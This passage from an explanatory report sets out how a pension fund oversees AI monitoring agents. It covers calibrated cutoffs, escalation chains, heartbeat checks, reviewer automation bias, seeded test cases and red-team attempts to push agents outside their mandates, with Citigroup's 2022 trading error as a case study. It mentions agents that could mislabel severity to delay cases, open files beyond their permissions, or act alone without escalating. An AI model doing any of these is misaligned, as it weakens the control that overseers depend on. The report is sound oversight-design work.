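These savings may not carry over to the pension fund. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, whereas the fund's ratio is 1%. The fund's predictor would have to distinguish a 0.5% chance of a problem from a 2% chance, which takes far more examples. The fund would also lack examples of missed problems, because it normally finds out whether an item had a problem only if someone reviewed it.

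### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose a cutoff from past cases and guarantee an average error rate without needing accurate probabilities. Suppose the fund has 99 past letters that contained real problems, and the agent has given each a score for how suspicious it looks. The fund wants to detect at least 90% of future problems:

1. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
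2. It takes the 10th lowest as the cutoff.
3. It escalates every new letter that scores at or above the cutoff.

If the next real problem resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores (the 99 past ones and its own). The chance that it is one of the 10 lowest, and so falls below the cutoff, is at most 10%. To guarantee a detection rate of 99%, the fund would have to use the lowest of the 99 past scores as its cutoff. With only 50 past cases, it could guarantee 99% only by escalating everything.

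*Conformal risk control* extends the idea from missed cases to other measures of loss, as *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) explains. These guarantees don't limit false alarms unless the institution includes false alarms in the loss. They also depend on exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. A new model version breaks this assumption, and so does calibrating only on problems the agent found itself, because those leave out the kind it tends to miss.

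Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails by setting cutoffs on one dataset and using them on another where the model's average error exceeded the target. The error among the answers that passed the cutoff exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A monitor that received the true answer for every item avoided this by certifying none of the 16, but an institution rarely has the true answers that soon.

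Kotte also calculates the minimum share of items that any such method must hold back. If a single item's error can be as high as 100%, the minimum is (μ − α) / (1 − α), where μ is the average error and α is the target. A model with an average error of 24% and a target of 10% must hold back at least 15.6% of its answers. The pension fund's minimum is tiny because real problems there are so rare. The fund's difficulty is telling the 10 real problems from the other 1,990 items.

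The guarantee is an average over all cases. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), an exact guarantee for each kind of case is generally impossible with a finite sample. The overall detection rate could therefore be 90% while the rate for changes of control is 50%, if those are rare. The fund can calculate a separate cutoff for each type of case, but it needs enough past cases of each.

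### Whether a model knows how sure it should be

The easiest way to estimate p is to ask the model, and the FSB draft mentions a low confidence score as one possible reason for a person to intervene. A fixed cutoff on this score works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found that the models stated 88% confidence on average but answered 79% of questions correctly. The gap depended on difficulty. On the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, the models stated 34.2% confidence when their true chance of being right was 9.6%. On the easiest version they were too cautious, stating 80.5% when their true chance was 92.0%.

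Rounding is also a problem for the fund, because a model that answers only in multiples of 5% can't apply a threshold of 1%. In the lifespan task, 91.4% of the answers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from models that reason at length before answering.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer at 0.105. But five models scored worse than 0.1875, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among the most recent. The test is also too small to show whether a model can tell a 0.5% chance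 from a 2% chance.

Even a strong model can be far too confident on very hard work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved 10.3% of them. The model had picked problems it expected to solve, which probably widened the gap. Its estimates were still useful for ranking, because it gave a problem it resolved a higher estimate than one it didn't resolve about 71% of the time.

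Evidence from financial documents is also discouraging. *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) found an average gap of up to 68 percentage points between models' confidence and their accuracy when they classified information in company reports. In *FinVerBench* (2026), 12 of 14 complete test runs caught at least 87% of the detectable errors in financial statements, but models struggled to distinguish these errors from discrepancies that are normal in real accounts. A monitoring agent with that weakness would catch most detectable errors but also raise many false alarms.

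Leaving the whole decision to the model is even riskier. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions to make, told them how accurate such predictions usually were, and let them choose whether to escalate. GPT-5-mini tended to act on its own once its accuracy exceeded about 53%, while Llama 3.3 70B tended to escalate even at very high accuracy. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. They also trained a smaller model to compare the costs. It chose correctly almost every time when it knew the accuracy, but only about 84% of the time when it had to estimate it. Since code can compare two costs without training, the model is needed only to estimate the accuracy.

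A ranking is easier to get from a model than an accurate probability, and it is sometimes enough. Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026), in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*, point out that picking the top 5% of items uses only their order, while a fixed cutoff such as "above 0.70" depends on the actual scores. Rescaling the scores can make them more accurate but never improves the order. In their test, which used news headlines to predict share prices, even the order barely separated right predictions from wrong ones.

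*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found that confidence estimation methods without special training ranked answers competitively, but on the harder tests they were too overconfident to set a safe cutoff. Trained methods that read the model's internal signals gave more trustworthy confidence scores, but an institution that rents a model from a supplier usually can't see those signals.

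The pension fund therefore treats the agent's score as a label and finds out what it means by counting. It adds a score from 0 to 100 to the reader's form, which remains safe because a number can't carry an instruction. Over 100 working days, staff establish how many items in each range were real problems, including a sample of those the agent considered harmless:

| Agent's score | Items | Real problems | Share real |
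|---|---|---|---|
| 70–100 | 4,780 | 800 | 16.7% |
| 40–69 | 6,070 | 100 | 1.6% |
| 0–39 | 189,150 | 100 | 0.05% |

A score of 50 corresponds to a probability of about 1.6%, which is above the 1% threshold. The fund has to count again whenever the model or prompt changes, because the same score may then correspond to a different probability.

### Comparing two settings

The table gives the fund a choice of two settings. Setting A escalates scores of 40 or more, and setting B only those of 70 or more. On an average day they compare as follows:

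| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 2% |
| Real problems escalated, out of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| False alarms, out of 1,990 harmless items | 99.5 | 39.8 |
| Total alerts | 108.5 | 47.8 |
| Cost of reviews at $20 | $2,170 | $956 |
| Loss from missed problems at $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Total daily cost | $4,170 | $4,956 |

Setting A saves $786 a day, or about $196,500 in a year of 250 working days. Both settings are much cheaper than reviewing nothing, which would cost $20,000 a day in avoidable losses, or reviewing everything, which would cost $40,000.

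The choice between settings A and B depends on the 60.7 alerts a day that only setting A produces, even though reviewers would probably prefer setting B, where one alert in six is real, compared with one in 12 under setting A. The extra alerts cost $1,214 a day to review and contain one real problem worth $2,000.

The same figures show how far the loss estimate can fall before the answer changes. If a review avoids less than $1,214, setting B is cheaper:

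| Avoidable loss per problem | Threshold | Cost of setting A | Cost of setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4% | $2,670 | $1,956 |
| $1,000 | 2% | $3,170 | $2,956 |
| $2,000 | 1% | $4,170 | $4,956 |
| $10,000 | 0.2% | $12,170 | $20,956 |

Reviewing the items below both cutoffs would cost another $37,830 a day to find the last problem, so it makes sense only if the average avoidable loss is higher than that.

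Losses can also vary widely around the average. If one real problem in 250 costs $400,000 and the others cost $400 each, the average is still about $2,000. A single threshold would then send reviewers too many small cases and too few that might be large, so the fund estimates the loss separately for each type of case where it can. For a change of control with an avoidable loss of $200,000, the threshold would be 0.01%, far lower than the agent's scores can measure. The fund therefore makes every formal notice of a change of control a hard trigger.

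The FSB draft says it is generally preferable for institutions to set performance thresholds before they see the results. It also makes sense for a team to estimate the loss from missed problems before it sees its queue, because afterwards it may be tempted to set the estimate too low.

### When reviewers run out of time

The team can complete 108 reviews a day, so setting A exceeds its capacity by half a case even on an average day, before counting any hard triggers. If one of the three reviewers is ill, capacity falls to 72. The result then depends on the order in which the others work, if a real problem that nobody reads that day counts as missed:

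| Policy with 72 reviews available | Reviews done | Real problems found | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A, in random order | 72 | 6.0 | $9,495 |
| Setting B | 47.8 | 8.0 | $4,956 |
| Setting A, highest scores first | 72 | 8.4 | $4,643 |

If reviewers take cases in random order, the more sensitive setting finds fewer problems than setting B, the stricter one, because reviewers spend too much of their time on false alarms. If they start with the highest scores, they finish every case setting B would have sent them and use the remaining time on the cases with the next-highest scores. A good ranking therefore helps even if the scores themselves are inaccurate. For this reason, the fund handles hard triggers first and sorts the other cases by score.

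The 36 reviews missed because of the absence would have cost $720 and avoided about $1,186 in losses, so finding a replacement at the same rate is worthwhile. If the fund can't find one, the owner and the head of compliance may approve a higher cutoff for a fixed period. Without either step, the lowest-scored cases carry over every evening and may never reach the front of the queue.

### Severity, recipients and deadlines

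The score determines whether an item needs a review. How quickly it needs one depends on what could happen in the meantime, so the fund gives every case one of three severity levels:

| Severity | Cases | Recipient | Accept within | Decide within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Limit breaches, formal notices of a key person's departure or a change of control | Head of investment risk | 30 minutes | The same working day |
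| Urgent | All other hard triggers | Senior reviewer | 2 hours | One working day |
| Standard | Cases escalated because of their score | Reviewer on duty | The same working day | Two working days |

The times are in working hours. Fixed code sets each case's level based on its type and trigger, because an agent that chose the level could delay a serious case by labeling it standard.

When an event starts a time limit, the deadline should run from the date of the event. Suppose a contract lets the fund withdraw its money without a fee within 30 days of a founder's departure. If the notice is dated 1 April and the fund receives it on the 20th, only 11 days remain. The case therefore shows both the contract's deadline and the internal one.

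The FSB draft says that effective oversight requires people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A standard reviewer at the fund may close or confirm a case, but can't end a manager's contract. Once she confirms a case that calls for that decision, the software passes it to the head of investment risk with a new deadline.

Incentive is the hardest of these to secure, because the person who knows most about a case is often the one it concerns. The recipient must be independent of the person the agent is monitoring. Before assigning a case, the software excludes:

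- the person whose action or decision the case concerns
- anyone who requested or approved that action
- anyone who reports to one of these people
- anyone who may not see all the documents behind the case.

The names come from the waiver register and the staff directory, not from the agent's report. If the software excludes both the recipient and the deputy, the case goes to the head of compliance, and then to the chair of the audit committee. A case about a waiver that Helen Marsh requested for her own department would therefore bypass both her and Peter Dunn, who reports to her, even though she owns the agent that monitors external managers.

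Excluded colleagues can still supply facts. The head of the external-manager team may well know why a founder stepped back, so a reviewer should ask her, but she can't close the case.

The reason for an escalation can also affect who should receive it. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with inadequate evidence to senior reviewers and using cases that expose a policy gap to improve the policy. At the fund, operations should handle a missing page, while a lawyer should review a contract clause with two possible meanings. If nobody clarifies the clause, the agent will escalate the same question every quarter.

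### When nobody answers

An escalation that nobody reads does no more good than a missed problem. The fund treats silence as a failure to decide, never as approval or dismissal. If nobody accepts a critical case, the software acts as follows:

1. After 15 minutes, it reminds the recipient.
2. After 30 minutes, it assigns the case to the deputy and informs the recipient.
3. After 60 minutes, it telephones the head of compliance.
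4. After 90 minutes, it telephones the chief investment officer and records a control failure, which someone must later explain.

The same exclusions apply at every step. If each of the four people had a 90% chance of answering in time, independently of the others, all four would fail to answer in only one case in 10,000. But their failures to answer are not independent on a public holiday or when the messaging system is down, so the later steps use the telephone and the fund keeps a duty list for holidays.

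Accepting a case meets only the first deadline. If the person who accepted it doesn't decide by the second, the software reassigns the case, just as it does when the first deadline passes. Without the second deadline, someone could accept a case, leave for a two-week holiday and block it by accident.

For a few critical cases, the fund has agreed on a temporary measure in advance. If nobody has decided within a day what to do about a manager's change of control, the payments system holds any new money intended for that manager. The hold is easy to reverse and does little harm over a day or two. The monitoring agent plays no part in the hold. Selling investments always requires a person's decision.

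### When the agent itself stops

An agent that has stopped sends no alerts, so someone looking only at the queue can't tell whether the agent has failed or has nothing to report. The fund therefore requires each agent's software to send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. A separate program on another machine raises an alarm if the signal doesn't arrive.

The signals come every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If the network lost 1% of them, an alarm after every missing signal would go off about three times a day, and staff would soon ignore it. The fund therefore raises an alarm only after three signals in a row are missing. If losses are independent, the network would cause such an alarm less than once in nine years, and the fund still learns of a real stoppage within about 15 minutes.

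A heartbeat proves only that the software is running. The model may be returning empty answers, or the connection to the document store may have failed. So the fund also checks the agent's work:

- Every evening, code compares the number of items that arrived with the number the agents examined or listed as unfinished. If 2,000 arrived and the log accounts for 1,940, someone has to find the other 60.
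- Code raises an alarm if the number of alerts is unusually low. Under setting A, the daily total should vary by about 10 either side of 108.5 if items are independent, so fewer than 70 would be very unlikely by chance.
- Staff plant known problems, called seeded cases, to check that the agent still detects them.

The program that listens for heartbeats can fail too, so the chain of checks has to end with a person who expects a message. The program sends the duty reviewer a short message at 8 a.m. every working day, and she telephones the IT department if the message doesn't come.

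Partial failures are harder to handle than a complete stop. JPMorgan Chase recommends checking whether an agent can recognise degraded conditions, avoid endless retries, escalate and fail in a controlled way. It also recommends considering what happens when a model supplier, database or tool becomes unavailable or gives inconsistent answers. If the external-manager agent can't open a contract, the fund's software tries to open it twice more, then marks the letter as unfinished and escalates it. If the agent continued without the contract, its conclusion would look like any other in the log.

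After a complete stop, people take over under the mandate's fallback rule, but the restart also needs planning. If all four agents miss a day and then examine two days' items at once, setting A produces about 217 alerts for a team that can review 108. Since the team has no spare time even on an ordinary day, the backlog won't clear until the fund brings in more reviewers.

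## Making sure the reviewer can judge the case

An escalation can reach the right person on time and still achieve nothing if the reviewer can't tell what is wrong, or if it arrives among hundreds of others. Both problems occurred within 15 minutes at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May 2022. The bank's controls used fixed rules rather than a language model, but they displayed warnings on people's screens much as a monitoring agent does.

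### Citigroup's 711 warnings

That morning a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. One of the tools for building such baskets was down, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The trader entered 58 million in the field for units of the index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a $444 billion order covering 349 stocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

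The trader did check the size, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price. The price feed had failed, so the system used a default price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, 65 of them were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The most useful warning, that the whole basket exceeded a $100 million limit, was at the bottom of the list and contained no figure. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the total value of the basket). The trader overrode the other 646 warnings with a single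 click, without scrolling down. A last box gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused them | 7 | $7bn |
| Other controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| Nothing suspended them | 42 | $24.6bn |

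At 09:07 the trader saw a large, fast-growing position in another system, went back and found the error. When the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, Citigroup had already sold shares worth $1.4 billion. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The bank lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling.

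Two monitoring teams could have caught the error sooner. In six seconds the trading system produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The desk that normally watched for these alerts was on leave and had handed over eight minutes earlier to a desk that mainly monitored clients' orders. The covering desk did not escalate the alerts. As the market fell, its staff phoned other desks and searched the newswires for the cause. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

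The warnings did reach people. The PRA notes that the covering desk could even see from its display that all 284 alerts came from one desk and one trader. But no alert showed the one fact that mattered, that somebody had entered a basket more than 7,000 times its intended size, so a person had to work that out from hundreds of rows.

Better wording might not have been enough, because the last box did give a single, roughly correct total and the trader accepted it. The notices don't give a reason, but a trader who has just seen the expected 58 million may not read another total closely. The FCA puts more weight on the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and it would have stopped the whole order. Likewise, when code can safely block an action, the pension fund doesn't rely on a reviewer to read a message about it.

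### What an escalation has to contain

Most of the fund's cases need judgement, so a message is unavoidable. Each one gives the rule at issue, the evidence with links to the source records, what the agent could not check, the options and the deadline. Suppose a letter from manager 31 arrives on Monday 19 April 2027 and mentions that a person named in the contract now has an advisory role:

| Part | Poor message | Useful message |
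|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Possible staffing issue at manager 31" | Contract clause 14.2: if a key person stops managing the portfolio, the fund may withdraw its money without a fee within 30 days |
| Evidence | "The latest letter suggests a change" | Page 6 of the letter, in the manager's words: "Since 6 April, Anna Keller has acted in an advisory role." Links to the page, the clause and the register of key people, which lists her |
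| Not checked | Nothing | The public register of licensed professionals and the manager's office, because the agent has access to neither |
| Options | "Please review" | Close the case with a reason; confirm it, which sends it to the head of investment risk; or ask operations to telephone the manager |
| Deadline | "As soon as possible" | Decide by 21 April. The right to withdraw without a fee ends on 6 May |

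The poor message is accurate, but the reviewer would spend most of her 10 minutes finding the letter, the page and the clause, and might never learn that the fund has only 17 days left to withdraw.

Ordinary code assembles the message, as it does every alert. The code needs the date of the event to calculate the contract's deadline, so the fund adds a date field to the reader model's form. A date, like a score, can't carry an instruction. Code also compiles the list of unchecked sources from failed requests in the audit log and a fixed list of sources closed to the agent. The fund doesn't use the model to generate this list, because a model that missed a contract would probably leave it out.

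Citigroup's screen replaced a missing price with a number that looked normal. The fund's software writes "not available" instead and moves that line to the top of the message.

The options given to the reviewer also need some care. Citigroup's pop-up let the trader either override every soft warning at once or cancel the whole basket. The fund's reviewers can close a single case or a group of cases with the same cause, and they write a sentence explaining why.

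### Workload and waiting times

Setting A, the more sensitive of the two cutoffs the fund compared, produces 108.5 alerts a day. At 10 minutes a case, reviewing them takes 18.1 hours, but the three reviewers have a combined 18 hours a day. The queue therefore grows by about half a case a day, or 125 cases in a working year, even if no reviewer is ever ill and no hard trigger adds a case. Setting B produces 47.8 alerts a day, which take only 8.0 hours to review.

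A workload of 17.8 hours would fit into the day on paper, but the queue would still be long. Alerts arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't save a quiet hour for later. A busy hour leaves a backlog that only spare time can clear, and at 99% use the whole team has 11 minutes of spare time a day. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = t × u / (1 − u)

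Here u is the share of the team's time spent on cases. The formula treats the team as one fast reviewer, and t is the average time that reviewer would take per case. For three reviewers who each take 10 minutes per case, t is 3 minutes 20 seconds. The formula also assumes that cases arrive at random, that some take much longer than others, and that any backlog carries over to the next day.

| Alerts a day | Share of time in use | Average wait, in working time |
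|---|---|---|
| 48 (setting B) | 44% | 3 minutes |
| 86 | 80% | 13 minutes |
| 97 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 103 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 107 | 99% | 5.5 hours |
| 108.5 (setting A) | over 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 97 to 107 alerts adds 10% to the work but makes the wait 11 times as long. Real waits would be even longer, because problems in markets come in clusters. If 284 alerts arrived at the fund in six seconds, as they did at Citigroup, grouping them by cause would leave one case to review. Reviewing them one by one would take 47 hours, or more than two and a half days of the team's time.

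Four years earlier, in May 2018, Citigroup's alert tool neither ranked alerts by size nor linked related orders, according to the PRA, so staff handled the alerts in sequence. They dealt with a rejected order to buy shares in a company but did not see the alert for the matching sale until the closing auction was over. The bank had bought two million shares with no sale to offset them, which cost it $2.7 million.

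Raising the cutoff is the quickest way to shorten a queue that is too long, but a temporary increase can easily become permanent. Citigroup used to suspend an order if the price moved by 5%, and in March 2020 it raised that cutoff to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the new cutoff until after the error of May 2022, when the FCA found that the 5% cutoff would have suspended more of the orders involved. The fund therefore allows a higher cutoff only for a fixed period, after which the software restores the old one.

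The fund would need a fourth reviewer to run setting A, which would reduce the share of time reviewers are busy to 75%. At $20 for 10 minutes, a reviewer costs $720 for her six hours, whether or not she is busy. Setting A with four reviewers would cost $4,880 a day, including $2,000 in losses from missed problems. Setting B needs only two reviewers but costs $5,440 a day because it misses more problems. Setting A is therefore cheaper even when the fund pays for the spare time, as long as the reviewers judge as well under the heavier load.

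### Too much trust and too little attention

Automation bias is the habit of relying too much on what a machine reports. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows a long run of harmless warnings. A reviewer with both might accept the agent's reading of a clause she hasn't opened, then close the next six cases because the last 20 turned out to be harmless.

Alert fatigue is hard to notice because it rarely produces a wrong answer. Under setting A, only one alert in 12 is real, so a reviewer who closed every case unread would be right about 92% of the time. She would also cancel out the agent's entire contribution. What counts for the fund is the share of real problems that both the agent and the reviewer recognise:

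combined detection rate = agent's detection rate × reviewer's recognition rate

Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the real problems they see under setting B but only 80% under setting A, because they are tired and in a hurry. They would then recognise 7.2 problems a day under either setting, since A shows them nine and B shows them eight. Setting A's extra 60.7 alerts would cost $1,214 a day without helping reviewers find any more problems.

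To prevent overreliance, the FSB draft recommends measuring and rewarding the quality of oversight decisions. Rewarding reviewers for the number of cases they close would encourage overreliance, and the pension fund doesn't use that number in appraisals.

It also changes the order in which the reviewer sees things. The screen first shows the passage, the clause and the question, and she enters her own answer. It then shows the agent's answers and score. She may change her answer, and the software records whether she does. She can still guess some of what is hidden, because she knows the agent escalated the case for some reason, and cases near the top of the queue have high scores. The extra step also adds a few seconds to every review. But if she agrees with the agent far more often after seeing its answer than before, the fund has a direct sign of automation bias.

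The best way to reduce alert fatigue is to reduce false alarms. The FSB draft suggests tracking when people override an AI system and using the patterns to improve both the system and the review process. Suppose reviewers' reasons for closing cases show that a quarter of setting A's false alarms come from one harmless phrase in managers' letters. If the fund can correct that, the daily total falls from 108.5 to about 84 and the average wait falls to 11 minutes. Staff test the new version on past real problems before the fund adopts it, because a correction that removes 25 false alarms a day may also remove the alert for a letter that used the phrase as a euphemism for a real problem.

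### Detecting rubber-stamping

A reviewer rubber-stamps when she records a decision without judging the case. The FSB draft suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, and overrides that may indicate a problem with the agent. JPMorgan Chase would also look at how often reviewers modify recommendations or pass cases on.

The suspicious pattern depends on the task. A reviewer who rubber-stamps proposed corrections to the register of key people would accept them all. One who rubber-stamps alerts would probably close them all, but a high closing rate is weak evidence of this because 92% of setting A's alerts are harmless. A run of closed cases is stronger evidence. Each reviewer handles 36 cases a day, and if the software assigns them at random, even a perfect reviewer will see no real problem on about one day in 23. Two such days in a row should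 happen only about once in 500 pairs of days, so when they do, the fund has a colleague reread a few of the cases.

The time a reviewer spends on each case can help decide which cases to reread. If she closes a case in 40 seconds without opening the contract clause, she probably hasn't compared the clause with the letter. But an experienced reviewer can close an obvious false alarm in a minute, and a long time may only mean that she took a break. Times also become useless once reviewers know they count, because anyone can leave a window open. Making reviewers scroll to the end of a message wouldn't help much either, since they would soon scroll without reading. On the fund's screen, reviewers must instead give a fact that appears only in the source record, such as the date a waiver expired.

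### Seeded cases for reviewers

The fund can measure how many real problems a reviewer misses by using seeded cases, whose correct answers it already knows. Approval patterns can suggest that she isn't reading, but they can't show how many problems she misses, because nobody knows how many there were. The compliance department writes 150 seeded cases a year, and the software mixes them into the queue so that each reviewer gets about one a week. At 10 minutes each, they take 25 of the team's 4,500 hours.

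Fifty of the 150 cases are harmless but contain alarming wording. Without them, a reviewer who confirmed everything would get a perfect result. The other 100 contain real problems. The agent's answers are right in 50 of these and wrong in the other 50. For example, the agent may record that a key person is "in post" although the quoted passage shows that she has left. If reviewers recognise 45 of the 50 problems when the agent is right and 35 of the 50 when it is wrong, the difference of 20 percentage points estimates how far the agent's errors mislead them. With so few cases, the true difference could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points.

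The results are even less reliable for individual reviewers, because each sees only about 33 of the planted problems in a year. A reviewer who recognises 30 and one who recognises 27 may be equally good. The fund uses the results to decide on training and workload, not to rank the three reviewers.

A seeded case must never cause a real action. If the reviewer confirms one, or asks operations to phone the manager, the software shows that it was a test before the request goes any further. Reviewers know that seeded cases exist but not when they will appear. Deputies and people covering for holidays also receive them, because the people who missed Citigroup's 284 alerts were covering for another desk.

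### Six forms of human oversight

Approving each case is only one way to supervise an agent. The FSB draft lists six forms, and the fund already uses five of them in different parts of its design:

| Form | Meaning in the FSB draft | At the pension fund |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision the AI makes | An analyst approves each correction to a register |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps to monitor performance, and people stay in control | Not in use at first |
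| Human-on-the-loop | A person intervenes periodically or when necessary, for example after a low confidence score | Reviewers judge escalated items and leave the rest |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | The mandate |
| Kill switch | People can halt or restrict the AI | The owner can stop an agent at any time |
| Contestability | People affected by an output can appeal | A manager can dispute a confirmed finding |

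Any of the six can exist only on paper, which the draft calls "nominal" oversight.

### Whether approving each decision can scale

Some commentators now treat human approval as unworkable. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* is subtitled "Regulators Concede Oversight Cannot Scale to Agentic AI" and relies partly on three discussions the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) gives a similar account of what firms told the Bank.

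The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) is milder, stating that the rise of agentic AI "challenged" the concept of a human in the loop. Commentators quote a stronger phrase, "wouldn't be sustainable", but it refers to the traditional way in which firms validate models by studying how inputs lead to outputs. The summary nowhere claims that approving each decision cannot scale. It also reports the views of the firms, not the Bank, and the firms would save money if regulators expected less human approval.

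Later statements go further. In February 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which includes firms and other experts, thought that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms move agents from back-office work to dealing with markets, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record the view that keeping a human in the loop may not be practical in all contexts. On 30 June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a conference that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person oversee everything an agent does, as reported in CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

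The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* also attributes the argument to the FSB, reporting that the draft favours human-in-command for agents because reviewing each decision does not scale. In the draft's guidance on human oversight, that form is meant for highly autonomous AI, but the guidance doesn't give that reason, and it keeps human approval for high-risk actions. Under the draft, institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

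Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a decision. If every tool request counts, the fund's agents could make up to 30,000 decisions a day, and approving them at 10 seconds each would take 83 hours. If every conclusion about an item counts, there are 2,000 a day, and the fund would need 56 people to check them. But if only escalated cases and proposed changes count, setting B leaves the three reviewers with more than half their time free. Ten times as many items would produce about 478 alerts and require 14 reviewers, which is expensive but possible.

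Speed matters as much as volume. An agent that trades or makes payments may have to act within seconds, and waiting for a person could defeat its purpose. Most of a monitoring agent's findings, however, keep their value for at least an hour. Breeden's remark therefore seems right about agent actions as a whole, but it is a poor reason for a pension fund to stop reviewing its alerts.

### Sampling and AI-assisted review

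Nobody at the fund approves the agents' conclusion that an item is harmless, and under setting B the agents reach that conclusion about 1,952 times a day. The usual way to check so many decisions is to review a sample. JPMorgan Chase considers periodic review or spot-checks adequate for lower-risk systems, and its other options include exception alerts and reviews after the event. But a sample would find a wrong payment only after the money had gone, and JPMorgan Chase still regards human approval as an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions.

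Setting B misses two problems a day, and checking a random sample of 50 unescalated items each day would take more than eight hours and find one problem about every 20 days. Using the agent's scores to choose the sample is much more efficient. About 61 of the unescalated items score between 40 and 69, and on average one of them is a real problem. Checking 20 of these at random takes a little over three hours and finds a problem about every three days. The fund also checks a few lower-scoring items, because otherwise it would never learn about the problems its agents rate as least suspicious.

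A second model could also check the first. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, called "AI as a judge". Suppose the fund runs two models, each with setting B's detection rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 2%, and escalates an item if either model flags it. If their errors are independent, the pair detects 96% of real problems and produces about 88 alerts a day, a higher detection rate and fewer alerts than setting A. If the second model repeats 90% of the first one's misses, the pair detects only 82%. Two copies of one model, or two models that read the same misleading letter, could well come close to 82%.

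A model can also help the reviewer directly, for example by summarising a long contract. This saves time on every case, but she may then judge the summary instead of the contract, and a second model can misread the same clause as the first. The fund lets a model find and highlight passages in the original document, but not write a recommendation. Before relying on a second model for checking, the fund would test it on real problems that the fund's own agents had missed, which the daily samples gradually uncover.

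## Testing the limits before the agent goes live

The pension fund tests its agents in December 2026, before the first mandate takes effect on 4 January 2027. It runs six tests, starting with the cheapest, and fixes any fault before starting the next test. If the permission check let the wrong requests through, for example, the later results would mean little.

| Test | What the fund does | Pass mark |
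|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Sends the permission check requests with known right answers | Every answer is right |
| Replay | Runs the agents on 120 past incidents | They find 51 of the 60 most recent |
| Seeded breaches | Plants 200 new problems among ordinary items | They find 180 of 200, and each agent finds 42 of its 50 |
| Missing data | Introduces 20 kinds of fault, alone and in pairs | Every fault reaches a person |
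| Attempts to push the agents outside their mandates | Makes 300 attempts | No prohibited action takes effect |
| Escalation drill | Sends critical cases through the real chain of people | Someone with authority decides each case before its deadline |

The owner and the head of compliance sign these pass marks before the first run. Suppose the agents then find only 176 of the 200 seeded breaches, or 88%. If their developers could discard five of the misses as unrealistic, the agents would pass with 176 of 195, just over 90%.

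The FSB draft recommends thresholds that separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that indicate serious trouble. For seeded breaches, the fund investigates any result from 170 to 179 and repeats the test with new cases. If the result is below 170, it redesigns the agent. The draft acknowledges that thresholds may be harder to set in advance for agents, because testers have to judge both whether an agent reached its goal and whether it took appropriate steps. The fund therefore gives every run two marks, one for the answer and one for the steps recorded in the log. If an agent correctly reports a founder's departure but tries to open the fee schedule along the way, it passes on the answer and fails on the steps.

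### Unit tests of the permission check

A unit test checks one piece of software on its own. The permission check is ordinary code, so engineers can often unit-test every possible case. For example, while the external-manager agent reads a letter from one of the fund's 40 managers, it may open only that manager's contract. The engineers test all 1,600 combinations of letter and contract (40 × 40), and the check should allow 40 and deny the other 1,560.

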